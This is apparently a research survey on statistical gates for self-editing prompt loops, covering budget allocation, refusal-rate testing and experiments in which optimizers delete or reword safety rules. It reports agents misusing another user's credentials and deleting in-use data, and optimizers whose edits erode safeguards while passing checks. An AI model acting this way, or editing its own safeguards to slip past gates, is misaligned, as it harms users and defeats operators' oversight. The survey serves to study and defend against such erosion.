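An edit to an agent's prompt or tools can also change the tasks the agent later faces. Sengupta's controller runs both versions on the same tasks, computes a lower confidence limit for the gain, and subtracts an allowance for this shift. Sengupta calls the safety of the whole closed loop an open question, and left the controller out of the live software-engineering runs because it took too long. A refusal check that uses a list of requests written in advance avoids part of the problem, because the candidate can't influence which requests it gets, but the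 list may still become unrepresentative of what users ask.

### Is a guarantee for each candidate enough?

ZayxShawn states that PACE's 5% limit on false acceptances applies to each candidate separately, with no correction across rounds. A version that limited the expected share of false acceptances over the run was so cautious that it sometimes missed the one real improvement. ZayxShawn treats the effect of reusing the same items across rounds as an empirical question.

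Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 searches of 40 rounds in each of four settings, and their results give this position some support. Testing every candidate at the 5% level led to at least one false acceptance in 3.35% to 3.95% of searches. Alpha-spending reduced that to between 0.15% and 0.20%, but nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect. With either method, at most one search in 2,000 accepted a harmful change.

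When the largest available gains were small, the stricter control cut the average number of useful changes per search from 1.30 to 0.32. A candidate with a gain of 0.10 had a 28.7% chance of passing at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the stricter level applied to the tenth candidate. No test using the same 512 observations could raise the chance above 14.6% at that stricter level.

One reason to control error across a whole run is bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over successive approved updates, which *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) links to the accumulated errors of separate approval tests. When Feng and colleagues simulated testing each update at the 5% level against the last approved version, the share of sick patients detected fell from 0.788 to 0.715.

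That result is weaker evidence for alpha-spending than it appears, because most of the fall came from comparing with a moving reference. A stricter error level would have slowed the fall without removing its cause. In another simulation, where proposals alternately improved and worsened, the same policy did slightly better than the policies with error control. A fixed limit such as 3% prevents drift caused by a moving reference, but false passes can still accumulate.

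But the evidence that separate 5% tests are good enough comes from tests for improvement, where most false acceptances did no harm. When the null hypothesis is a failure rate of 3% or more, every false pass lets through a degraded prompt. If each accepted candidate goes live at once, a 64% chance of deploying at least one degraded prompt is hard to defend, and alpha-spending is worth its drawbacks. If only the final prompt goes live, the operator can use separate 5% tests during the search, then certify the final prompt with a single test on requests the loop has never used.

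## Dividing a fixed evaluation budget among candidates

Giving every candidate the same number of harmful requests is simple, but it wastes many calls on prompts that the operator would never choose because they score too low on the task or have already failed several requests. The operator can do better by using most of the calls on the few candidates that might be chosen.

### Three ways to spend 10,000 calls

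In the running example, 80 acceptable candidates fail on 1% of harmful requests and 20 degraded ones fail on 3%. As before, suppose the degraded candidates score one standard deviation higher on the task on average. If the incumbent also scores one standard deviation above the average acceptable candidate, about 23 of the 100 candidates beat it, and ten of those are degraded.

The first plan runs 100 requests on every candidate. The second screens every candidate with 50 requests and keeps those that refuse all 50. It then runs 303 new requests on the 16 remaining candidates with the best task scores, allowing up to four failures. The third plan tests only candidates that beat the incumbent on the task, giving each about 440 requests and allowing six failures.

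The table shows averages. The last column is the chance that the accepted prompt with the best task score is degraded.

| Plan | Calls | False passes | False rejections | Acceptable prompts accepted | Winner is degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests each, no failures allowed | 10,000 | 0.95 | 51 | 29 | 15% |
| 100 requests each, one failure allowed | 10,000 | 3.9 | 21 | 59 | 34% |
| Screen of 50, then 303 for 16 finalists | 9,848 | 0.14 | 34 | 11 | 3% |
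| About 440 for each candidate that beats the incumbent | about 10,000 | 0.22 | 2 | 11 | 4% |

The second and third plans accept far fewer of the acceptable prompts, but the operator needs only one. Most of the second plan's false rejections happen in the screen, which rejects about 32 acceptable candidates. Another 35 pass the screen but score too low on the task to reach the final.

Allowing one failure in 50 at the screen keeps 91% of acceptable candidates instead of 61%. But more degraded ones also reach the final, and the chance of a degraded winner rises to about 6%, so a more forgiving screen is not clearly better.

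The final also has to use new requests. Every finalist refused all 50 screening requests, some by luck, so counting those results toward the 303 would save 800 calls but let about 12% of degraded finalists pass instead of 5%.

The third plan's reliability depends on the incumbent's task score. If that score is average, about 57 candidates beat it, and each gets only 176 requests. With one failure allowed, the chance of a degraded winner is about 9%.

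Once the search is over, a variant of the third plan does much better than all of these. The operator ranks the candidates by task score and tests them in that order until one passes. The budget covers 11 tests of 884 requests each. If each test allows up to 11 failures, a degraded candidate passes at most 0.05% of the time and an acceptable one about 80% of the time. The chance of accepting any degraded prompt is therefore at most 0.55%. On average, the operator needs between three and four tests, or about 3,000 calls. In about 0.5% of searches, no candidate passes.

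This works because the candidates that matter can already be identified from their task scores. It doesn't help during the search, when the loop must select prompts to rewrite before the later candidates have been generated.

### Successive halving, racing and TRIPLE

Statisticians study this kind of problem as best-arm identification. The name comes from a gambler who tries several slot machines, or "arms", to find the one that pays best. In the fixed-confidence version, the gambler sets an error rate and tries to use as few pulls as possible. In the fixed-budget version, the gambler has a set number of pulls and tries to maximize the chance of picking the best machine.

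*Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies fixed-budget best-arm identification to prompts, treating each prompt as an arm and each scored run as a pull. Its framework, TRIPLE, can use any fixed-budget method, including sequential halving, also called successive halving. Sequential halving splits the budget equally across rounds, tests all surviving prompts equally in each round, and then drops the worse half.

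For 100 prompts and 10,000 runs, there are seven rounds. Each prompt gets 14 runs in the first round, each of the 50 remaining prompts gets 28 in the second, and each of the last two gets 714 in the seventh.

With 30 candidates and only 150 runs, the prompts chosen by sequential halving were on average 15% more accurate, in relative terms, than those chosen by even testing. The comparison used GPT-3.5 on 12 tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. The advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at 30 runs per prompt all the methods did about equally well.

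Those gains may not carry over to refusals, because failures are too rare to guide the early rounds. After 14 harmful requests each, about 83 of the 100 candidates in the running example have no failures. Halving has to drop 50, so it drops the 17 with a failure and another 33 chosen more or less at random from those tied at zero. Ranking by task score and using the harmful requests only to rule candidates out avoids most of these random cuts.

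TRIPLE also has versions that represent each prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then group similar prompts or train a model to predict their scores. Sharing information between similarly worded prompts lets these versions handle 150 prompts with 100 runs. This is risky for refusals, because adding "treat coursework questions as legitimate" to a long prompt may barely change its embedding but greatly change what the model refuses.

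Racing drops a candidate when a statistical test finds strong enough evidence against it, instead of dropping a fixed share of candidates. All surviving candidates are scored on the same growing list of items. *CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025) uses racing in a prompt optimizer. It scores prompts on one block of items at a time and drops a prompt when more than a set number of others are significantly better.

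They deliberately don't correct for the number of tests, because a correction would keep weak prompts in the race for longer. That is reasonable for a screen, where a mistaken elimination loses one prompt. But surviving an uncorrected race is not evidence that a prompt is safe.

Later methods combine the two ideas. *AdaEva* (2026) uses successive halving within a language-model search for algorithms and increases the number of test problems geometrically each round. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) eliminates a fixed quota of candidates each round but always keeps the parent, so an unlucky round can't remove the version already in use. *GAAPO* (2025) warns that halving on small subsets can discard good prompts very early.

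No adaptive method is best on every problem. *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) compares adaptive methods with an ideal tester who knows the candidates' true averages and fixes the best division of the budget in advance. The ideal tester's probability of choosing the wrong candidate falls exponentially as the budget grows. For any adaptive method with K ≥ 3 candidates, there is a problem on which the method's exponential rate is at most 1/(1 + ln(K)/8) of the ideal tester's, or about 63% for 100 candidates.

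### Cheap feedback during the search

In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated the use of scores to guide the next rewrites from their use to decide which version the search returns. They studied scaffolds, the programs that coordinate an agent's model calls and tools, but the loop is similar to a prompt optimizer's.

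The EvalAlloc method runs the first ten candidates on all 300 items and later ones on only 60. After the search, it applies four rounds of successive halving and reuses every earlier result. Across four benchmarks, its average test score was 70.8% in one search framework and 72.3% in another, compared with 69.7% and 70.9% for running every candidate on every item. EvalAlloc used about half as many runs.

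Each setting had three runs, and the runs differed widely, so a gain of about one point could be chance. The results do support the weaker claim that sparse scoring used about half as many runs without an obvious loss. Skipping the final selection stage lowered the average by 1.7 points.

A refusal check could follow the same pattern, using a few dozen requests per candidate during the search and saving most of the calls for a final test on new requests.

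### The best task score within a safety limit

Ordinary best-arm identification is the problem of finding the candidate with the highest score. A prompt loop with a refusal gate has to find the highest task score among prompts whose failure rate is below a limit, a problem called best feasible arm identification. The hard cases are prompts whose task scores are close to that of the best acceptable prompt, and high-scoring prompts whose failure rates are close to the limit.

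Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, study the case in which performance and safety need separate tests, as they do here. Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's performance and for its rate on each safety constraint. It repeats these steps:

1. Among the candidates that could still have the best performance, pick the one with the highest measured score and the rival with the highest upper confidence limit.
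2. Run one performance test on each. If a candidate has not yet been shown to be safe, also run one safety test on it.
3. Drop a candidate if its interval for any constraint is entirely above the limit.
4. Drop a candidate if its performance is clearly below that of one already shown to be safe.

It stops when one candidate is clearly the best performer and has been shown to be safe, or when none is left.

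The number of tests depends on how easy it is to rule out each candidate. For a high-scoring unsafe prompt, the cost is 1/(distance from the safety limit)². For a safe prompt with a lower score, it is 1/(distance from the best safe score)². A prompt that is both unsafe and lower-scoring costs the smaller of the two, and the winner costs both, because it has to be shown to be safe and better than its safe rivals. If H is the sum of these costs and δ is the permitted error rate, any valid method needs at least

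2H × ln(1/(2.4δ))

tests on average. The algorithm matches this up to constants and logarithmic factors as δ approaches zero.

Prompts close to the limit use the most requests because the number needed is inversely proportional to the squared distance from the limit. The formula assumes normal data with a variance of 1, so the estimates here are scaled by 0.02, the approximate variance of pass/fail results when the failure rate is near 2%. With a limit of 2% and δ = 5%, a high-scoring prompt with a 4% failure rate adds about 210 requests to the total, one at 3% adds about 850, and one at 2.5% adds about 3,400. If a prompt is exactly at the limit, no number of requests can determine which side it is on.

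In a simulation with several kinds of weak candidate, checking every candidate's safety first took 4.0 times as many tests as the algorithm, and finding the best performer before checking its safety took 3.5 times as many. Checking safety first worked best when every rival to the correct choice scored higher but was clearly unsafe, and checking performance first worked best when every candidate was safe.

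Mukherjee and Moharir (2026) study the fixed-budget version in *Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits*. They call an unsafe candidate "risky" if it scores at least as well as the best safe one. Many of the degraded prompts in the running example fit this definition. Their algorithm drops one candidate per round and uses some of its samples on measurements close to the limit. The probability of choosing the wrong candidate falls exponentially as the budget grows.

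The results are unsuitable as a safety certificate because, when a measurement looks unsafe, the algorithm can keep sampling it until it looks safe or the candidate's reserve runs out. This protects good candidates from early bad luck, but it also makes a passing result more likely. In the theory, choosing a slightly worse safe prompt also counts as the same mistake as choosing an unsafe one, though an operator would probably consider the unsafe choice worse.

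Another approach builds the limits into the optimizer. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in a different method also called *CAPO*, weight each constraint separately in the score. A constraint's weight rises when the leading prompts exceed its limit and falls when they are below it. One of the method's two variants met all the limits in all six combinations of task area and model, while each fixed-score baseline met all the limits in at most one.

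Those successes are measured averages, which Dong and colleagues say do not guarantee the true rates. The distinction matters a lot for refusals because a degraded candidate has a 22% chance of refusing all 50 of 50 requests, and the optimizer would treat that result as room to put less weight on safety.

### Learning more from each call

A harmful request is most useful if the model responds to it differently under acceptable and degraded prompts. Kaur measures this difference in bits per refusal, using |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|, where q₁ and q₀ are the failure rates under a degraded and an acceptable prompt. With rates of 3% and 1%, each refusal gives 0.029 bits of evidence that the prompt is acceptable. The rates on the borderline requests described earlier were 20% and 5%, so each refusal there gives 0.248 bits, more than eight times as much.

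EvalAlloc uses its ten fully tested candidates to find the requests on which results vary most, then tests every later candidate on nearly the same 60 requests. In replays of past searches, this method ranked pairs of close candidates correctly 73% of the time, compared with 65% when all candidates shared a random set and 63% when each had its own.

The method assumes that later candidates will differ on the same items as early ones, which is a serious weakness for safety. If the model refuses a chemistry request framed as coursework under each of the first ten prompts, the item looks uninformative and is dropped. The loop then misses the failure if the model complies under the 40th prompt. Every check should therefore include a random sample of the requests that would otherwise be dropped.

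Scores on informative items also can't be read as failure rates, because those items are harder than average. Luo and colleagues correct for this with a model that predicts the missing results. In the final selection, they use a difference estimator, which is the average of the observed results plus a multiple of the gap between the average prediction for all items and the average prediction for the observed ones. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) warns that biased predictions can lead to the wrong choice. EvalAlloc runs its last eight candidates on every item, so its final choice doesn't rely on predictions.

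**Stratifying by harm type.** The operator divides the requests into types and draws a set number from each. If type h makes up a share W_h of the target mix and gets n_h requests, the estimated failure rate is the weighted average of the types' rates, with variance

Σ W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h.

The variance of the estimated failure rate is lowest when n_h, the number of test requests from category h, is proportional to W_h√(p_h(1 − p_h)), where W_h is the category's share of harmful requests and p_h is its failure rate. Suppose fraud makes up 10% of harmful requests, and a degraded prompt fails on 21% of fraud requests and 1% of the rest, which is 3% overall. With 300 requests, the best allocation uses 94 on fraud instead of its proportional share of 30. The variance is 42% lower than for a simple random sample of the same size, which would need 514 requests to match it.

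This allocation depends on a guess about where the prompt is weak. If a candidate fails on 3% of each type, the same allocation gives a variance 21% higher than simple random sampling. A pilot on one weakened prompt may therefore be a poor guide for a search that produces many different prompts.

**Weighting back to the target mix.** If a test over-represents some types of request, each result needs to be weighted by its type's share of the target mix divided by its share of the test. For example, if fraud requests are 10% of the target mix but half of the test, each fraud result gets a weight of 0.2 and every other result gets a weight of 1.8. In a test of 300 requests, one failure outside fraud then adds 0.6 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

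The weights remove the bias only if the target mix is right and every kind of request had some chance of selection. They also make a result with no failures harder to interpret. If a test includes 150 non-fraud requests and all are refused, the upper bound on the non-refusal rate for that type is 2.0%. A proportional test with 270 such requests, all refused, would give an upper bound of 1.1%.

A judge can score each response from 0 for a full refusal to 1 for full help, instead of recording only pass or fail. If a degraded prompt causes many partial answers for every complete one, graded scores can make the change detectable sooner.

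Choosing finalists by graded scores assumes that partial answers reliably predict complete ones. They may not, and an average score can hide the difference between the two. Three fully harmful answers in 100 give the same average as 30 harmless hedges that score 0.1 each. Operators who use graded scores this way should still count complete failures in the final test.

### More search or more measurement

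With a fixed number of calls, testing each candidate on more requests means testing fewer candidates. If the operator divides 10,000 calls among 33 candidates, with 303 harmful requests each, the chance of a degraded winner is about 7%, compared with 15% for 100 candidates on 100 requests each. The smaller search lowers the task score only slightly, because about 21 acceptable prompts pass instead of 29, and the best of them is typically 1.9 standard deviations above their average instead of 2.0.

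Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, give a formula for this trade. Their optimizer, BudgetAPO, first runs the starting prompt on 16 items to estimate the standard deviation σ of its scores. It then tests every candidate on the same s = (σ/τ)² items, where τ is the standard error it aims for, within a range of 10 to 30 items. With a budget of B calls and k candidates per step, the number of steps is

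(B − 16 − s) / (k × s), rounded down.

For 250 calls and two candidates per step, that allows 11 steps with 10 items but only 4 with 25.

At that budget, BudgetAPO averaged 63.5% over seven benchmarks and five models, against 61.5% for the best competing method. GEPA returned its starting prompt in 86% of runs, compared with 13% for BudgetAPO. The budget put GEPA at a disadvantage because its first validation pass alone could take 300 calls, but the result shows that measurement can use up the budget before a search finds a better prompt.

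The formula would choose far too few requests if an operator applied it to refusals without changing the target. An incumbent that fails to refuse 1% of requests will still refuse all 16 in the first run 85% of the time. The estimated σ is then zero, and the rule chooses its minimum of 10 items. Even with the correct σ, about 10 points, the default target of 10 points gives a sample of one request. Refusal results vary little in absolute terms, but the differences that matter are even smaller. A target of half a point gives a sample of 396 requests.

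Using more task examples to compare candidates doesn't always improve the task score. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered loops, held-out gains grew with the size of the selection set on question sorting but not on school maths. An operator may therefore be able to keep the task set small and use the remaining evaluations on harmful requests, where having too few examples is a bigger problem.

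## What happened when statistical gates were run in self-editing loops

Researchers have run several of these gates inside loops that rewrite their own prompts, instructions or code. Trials that measured task accuracy had mixed results on whether a statistical gate leads to a better final prompt. Safety declined in the trials that also measured it, and adding more task items does not prevent such losses and can make them more likely.

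### One large gain among useless edits

ZayxShawn tested PACE, the paired betting gate described earlier, on small Qwen2.5 models solving school maths problems. Another model rewrote the Qwen models' system prompt. The gate used the same 40 development items in every round, and ZayxShawn used a separate pool of 120 items to check whether accepted changes had really helped.

In one experiment, ZayxShawn put a damaging instruction in the starting prompt, so that deleting it would bring a large gain. Greedy acceptance, which keeps any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent, made about three changes per run. Of these changes, 30% to 42% brought no improvement on the separate pool, and 10% to 33% lowered accuracy. In each of five runs, PACE accepted only the useful edit.

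Five is a small sample, so even with no false changes, the 95% upper bound on their rate is 45%. The gain was also easy to detect, at 57 points for one model and 74 for the other, and an ordinary fixed-size paired test did just as well. PACE needs at least eight wins to accept a change, which is a lead of 20 points on 40 items. When ZayxShawn used a milder instruction that lowered the score by about 18 points, greedy acceptance recovered all 18 on average and PACE recovered 14.

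In another experiment, no large gain was available and the model's answers varied at random. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, 72% to 100% of which did not help, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. PACE made fewer than one change per run on average, and accuracy stayed within about a point of where it started.

### Many smaller gains

Hu and Tang's pre-registered trial compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. The first was McNemar's test at the 5% level. The second, select-then-confirm, picked the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. The third, the Bayes gate, used a pilot run to estimate the usual effect of a rewrite, then accepted a candidate only if its expected true gain was positive.

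If measurement errors are independent, the Bayes gate requires a measured gain above

−μe²/s²,

where μ is the average true gain of a rewrite, s is the standard deviation of the true gains, and e is that of the measurement errors. If the average rewrite loses 5 points, s is 5 and e is 10, a candidate must appear to gain more than 20 points.

The table adds up eight runs in each of four combinations of model and task. Gains are average points of held-out accuracy.

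| Rule | Changes accepted, 16 items | Lowered accuracy | Gain | Changes accepted, 64 items | Lowered accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69 | 19 | 7.2 | 111 | 34 | 9.3 |
| McNemar | 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 28 | 5 | 7.7 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5 | 5.6 | 60 | 16 | 8.6 |
| Bayes gate | 50 | 15 | 5.0 | 82 | 25 | 8.1 |

Every stricter rule accepted fewer bad changes than greedy acceptance, but none beat it on average. With 16 items, the Bayes gate finished 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance (95% interval: 4.3 behind to 0.1 ahead). The trial had 80% power to detect an improvement of 3.2 points, so it could have missed a smaller one, but the interval makes an improvement of more than 0.1 points unlikely.

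The same rules did help when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, and the Bayes gate did 0.77 points better than greedy. An effect they call lock-in may explain the difference. Over a whole run, if an incumbent scores high by chance on the reused items, later candidates must beat that inflated score, so greedy acceptance becomes stricter without any statistical test. In a small comparison with three runs per version, drawing new items each turn doubled the number of accepted changes and reduced the final gain from 21.3 points to 14.4.

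The two trials also differed in the gains available. ZayxShawn's loop contained one very large gain among mostly useless edits, so a strict gate risked rejecting little of value. On question sorting, Hu and Tang's loops produced real gains that were often too small for the test to detect. With 16 items, a rewrite needs at least five wins to pass McNemar's test, which is a lead of 31 points. On the bank messages, where few rewrites helped, the test accepted none and finished 0.6 points ahead of greedy acceptance.

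Lock-in was probably weaker in ZayxShawn's random-answer experiment than in Hu and Tang's, because the answers changed from round to round. Hu and Tang stored one result for each prompt and item within a run.

### Counting what an edit breaks

An edit can raise the average score while breaking tasks that the current version solves. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) designed a gate that counts these regressions separately. They tested it on agents that edit a "skill document", a set of written instructions for doing a job.

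SAGE runs both versions on the same items and counts w wins and ℓ regressions. It accepts an edit only if all of these hold:

- w − λℓ is positive, where λ is at least 1 and sets how many wins are needed to offset one regression.
- The wins are statistically significant. The p-value is the chance of at least w wins among the w + ℓ changed items if each is a win with probability λ/(1 + λ).
- The share of previously solved items that the edit breaks is no higher than a fixed cap.

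With λ = 1, the significance test is McNemar's exact test. At the 5% level, an edit that breaks one item needs 7 wins to pass when λ = 1 and 12 when λ = 2.

Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with greedy acceptance on five benchmarks and four models, using the same optimizer to propose edits. SAGE had a lower regression rate in 19 of the 20 settings and tied in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on OfficeQA, a test of questions about office documents, the rate was 42.8% under greedy acceptance and zero under SAGE. SAGE also had the higher final score in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average. The paired comparison without the significance test gave 6.2 of those points.

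These results are much more favourable than Hu and Tang's, perhaps because greedy edits broke so many solved items (between 27% and 46% on two of the benchmarks). But the paper gives no error bars, no scores for the unedited documents and no counts of accepted edits. A regression rate of zero could therefore mean that SAGE accepted only clean edits or that it accepted hardly any. Wang and colleagues also note that they reused the validation set, so the error rate applies to one comparison rather than the whole run.

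The regressions here are task failures, but an operator could apply the same cap to lost refusals. The cap applies to the measured share, which can fall below the true share when the sample is small. Suppose the incumbent refuses all 50 harmful requests and the cap is 2%, which allows one lost refusal. A candidate that fails to refuse 3% of harmful requests would still meet the cap about 56% of the time.

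### Safeguards that cover for one another

A prompt often contains several rules against the same harm. If one rule is enough to prevent it, an optimizer can delete another without causing visible harm. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied this in 411 loops with ten acceptance rules.

One of their test environments was AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The agent had notes containing login details, and in some tasks the relevant note held another user's working password. A program checked whether the agent had acted in the wrong account. The prompt had four safeguards:

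- a label on each note naming its owner,
- an instruction to check a noted login against the requester's own,
- an instruction to check the account after logging in,
- an instruction to use only the requester's credentials.

The other environment was OpsSim, a simulated operations service in which a careless clean-up could delete data still in use. It also had four safeguards, including a rule to ask the owner before deleting anything.

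The team measured harm under all 16 combinations of four safeguards. In AppWorld, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash misused credentials in 69% of trap tasks with no safeguards and in none with all four. The owner labels alone reduced misuse to zero, and the login check alone reduced it to 0.8%. Deleting either one while the other remained therefore made almost no difference, which So and colleagues call a masked deletion.

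A prompt counted as protected if its harm rate was at most 5%. Its margin was the smallest number of safeguards whose deletion could push the rate above 5%. The full AppWorld prompt had a margin of 2, because deleting both the labels and the login check raised the rate to 5.8%.

Masked deletions, which left the prompt protected, caused new harm in 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42.2% for deletions that left it unprotected. A gate that checked all four trap tasks in a typical batch would therefore detect a masked deletion with probability 1 − 0.984⁴, or about 6%. At a new-harm rate of 0.8%, an 80% chance of seeing even one case requires about 200 pairs of runs. Detecting a rise in the harm rate from 0.8% to 2.5% would take about 700 runs of each version.

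A larger sample can measure these small increases, but not the lost safety margin. After a masked deletion, the prompt is still safe enough under the current model, but it has lost a backup, and the next deletion may expose the loss.

### Drift and selection

In 393 of the loops, a program proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard at each turn, usually for eight turns. The gate usually compared the two prompts on 40 tasks, about four of them traps. So and colleagues approximate the chance of acceptance as

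P(greedy accepts) ≈ Φ(z) and P(paired test accepts) ≈ Φ(z − z_α), with z = g√n/σ.

Here g is the average gain in task success from the deletion, n is the number of tasks, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference on one task. As before, Φ is the cumulative normal curve and z_α is 1.645.

If the deletion doesn't affect task success, z is zero and acceptance depends on chance. The formula gives greedy acceptance a 50% chance of accepting the deletion, or somewhat less because ties count as rejections. The paired test accepts it at most 5% of the time. Borrowing a term from genetics, So and colleagues call this case "drift". They use "selection" for the case where deleting the safeguard really improves task success, so z is large and both gates tend to accept the deletion.

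The AppWorld safeguards reduced task performance only slightly, so those loops were cases of drift. Loops using greedy acceptance accepted 48% of the proposed deletions, and five of the six became unprotected. Loops using McNemar's test accepted 4%, and none of the six became unprotected. But in the researchers' model, a loop using McNemar's test has a 19% chance of becoming unprotected by turn 64 and a 77% chance by turn 200.

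OpsSim showed clear selection against safeguards. When the agent had only three steps per task, the safeguards used up steps it needed for the work. DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. For three of the models, the rule to ask the owner was the only safeguard that was enough by itself. The paired test still accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete that rule from the full prompt, and the loops for these models became unprotected in 4, 3 and 6 of their 6 runs, respectively.

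With four steps per task, the safeguards did not reduce task success. The team then had the owner not reply on some tasks, so that the rule to ask the owner reduced task success by a controlled amount. With the paired gate, 0, 0, 1, 6 and 4 of 6 loops lost protection when the reduction was 0, 3, 8, 15 and 32 points, respectively.

With larger batches, loops also lost safeguards that lowered the score by less. When the safeguard lowered the score by 15 points, all six loops with 20-task batches stayed protected, while all six with 40-task batches lost protection. With 120-task batches, five of six loops lost protection when the safeguard lowered the score by only 3 points. That last result is less certain because the team drew the 120 tasks from a pool of 60 ordinary and 60 trap tasks, so many ordinary tasks appeared more than once. Counting each task once would have reversed the gate's decision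 on 4 of the 10 deletions it accepted with these batches.

### Two kinds of power

Suppose deleting a safeguard lets the model solve 5% of tasks that it previously failed, without failing any it previously solved, and causes new harm in 1.6% of trap tasks. The 5% figure is invented. One task in ten is a trap, and the gate applies McNemar's exact test to task success.

| Tasks in the batch | Test confirms the task gain | Batch contains any new harm |
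|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 40 | 5% | 6% |
| 120 | 72% | 18% |

The larger batch gives the test much more power to confirm the task gain, and so to accept the deletion, but it raises the chance of detecting the safety loss far less. An operator who reports that a gate has 80% power therefore needs to specify whether that is power to detect the task gain or the safety loss. PACE and SAGE are designed to accept only real task gains, and a deletion that really improves the task can pass both.

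Small batches are a poor solution because they also block useful edits. With 40 tasks, the paired test accepted a harmless edit with a real gain of 7.5 points only 8% of the time. Raising the significance level to 20% increased that rate to 54%, but the test then accepted 17% of masked deletions.

### Harm audits and weaker models

In AppWorld, So and colleagues tested several gates that check for harm directly, running six loops with each. The last column shows how often the final prompts led a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, to misuse credentials in trap tasks.

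| Gate | Extra harm runs | Loops that became unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | none | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, with a veto for new harm in the batch | none | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, with a large harm audit | 120 per version | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Greedy, with a test of each remaining safeguard's loss | 30 per safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
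| McNemar | none | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The veto worked well against deletions that exposed the prompt, detecting new harm in 14 of 18, but it detected new harm in only 2 of 29 masked deletions. The large audit kept every loop protected under DeepSeek, though five of its six final prompts had a margin of only 1. McNemar's test looks best here because it accepted almost no edits, and the OpsSim results show how it fails when a safeguard has a substantial downside.

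In an OpsSim version where each trap had only one safeguard, the large audit rejected all 23 harmful deletions that greedy acceptance would have accepted. The veto in the ordinary batches let five of six loops become unprotected. A larger harm sample therefore prevents harmful deletions when safeguards don't overlap, but it can't preserve backup safeguards.

Those backups mattered when the team gave the final prompts to another model. With one prompt, DeepSeek misused credentials in 2.5% of trap tasks, while Qwen3-30B did so in 57.5%. Among all the final prompts that were still safe under DeepSeek, those from gates without a significance test led Qwen3-30B to misuse credentials in 30% of runs, compared with 0.4% for those from gates that used McNemar's test.

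Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the owner labels, while DeepSeek could use either the labels or the login check. Prompts that kept the labels and at least one other safeguard led to misuse in 2 of 200 runs, compared with 89 of 200 for prompts without labels, which is strong evidence that the missing rules mattered. But Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so it would be a poor choice for this job. With two stronger models, the gap between gates was only 2.5 points and could have been zero.

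### GEPA changed behaviour without changing the safety rules

The team also ran GEPA three times on the AppWorld prompt, scoring only task success. GEPA could edit the credential rules, the notes, their header and a section of tips. All three final prompts kept the credential rules word for word, and none caused harm under DeepSeek.

But two of them had new wording in the notes. One included an instruction to log in as the named owner with "these exact credentials" whenever needed. Under Qwen3-30B, these two prompts led to misuse in 2 and 5 of 40 trap runs, versus none of 80 for the original. The failures came from only a few tasks, so they suggest a risk but can't be used to estimate how often GEPA weakens safety.

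Reading the safety rules would not have revealed the problem. A language-model judge flagged 17 of GEPA's proposed changes to the credential rules, but 13 of those changes made the rules stricter. The judge missed the new wording in the notes.

The optimization also brought little benefit. The final prompts solved 35% to 45% of fresh ordinary tasks, compared with 40% for the original.

### Two ways to keep the backups

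A simpler remedy is to stop the optimizer from changing safety text. So and colleagues tried this in four loops where a language model could otherwise rewrite the prompt freely. The final prompts had the highest task success of any group in that experiment, and Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 1.9% of runs with them. In three-step OpsSim, freezing only the rule to ask the owner kept all six loops protected, but task success was 5 points lower than with greedy acceptance.

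*Safe Personal RSI* (2026) similarly limits edits to named blocks of the prompt. With either approach, someone must know which text matters for safety, and new text elsewhere can still undermine that text. One of the prompts with frozen safety text gained a tip discouraging "extra profile/account checks".

The other remedy is to remove each remaining safeguard in turn and test whether the prompt stays safe. The gate accepts a candidate only if it passes all these tests. In AppWorld, this kept every loop protected with no loss of task success. It took 1,228 harm runs over six loops, about as many as the large audit. In three-step OpsSim, it also kept every loop protected, but it lowered task success by 35 points because it preserved three safeguards that reduce task success.

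This test has its own sampling error. With 30 runs per safeguard, a version with a true harm rate of 10% passes a 5% limit about 18% of the time. The test also protects only whole rules, not their wording. In all three loops with free rewriting, the optimizer weakened the login check and still passed the gate.

### Failures that the loop detects but keeps

A loop can also go wrong after its tests have found a problem. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rewrite code to reduce its running costs. The programs had to check whether users had permission for each action. A program might save money by reusing an earlier answer, but become unsafe when the permission system changes.

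The researchers introduced such a change after several rounds of editing. In 22 of 48 runs, a loop that ranked programs by their old test scores kept using an unsafe program even though its archive contained a correct one. Retesting the stored programs and choosing by the new scores removed every failure on the main test set, but 6 of the 48 selected programs were still unsafe with new combinations of events.

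The same applies to saved refusal results, including those for an original prompt that an operator uses as a fixed reference. The operator needs to rerun the saved prompts when the model, the safety policy or the important kinds of harmful request change.

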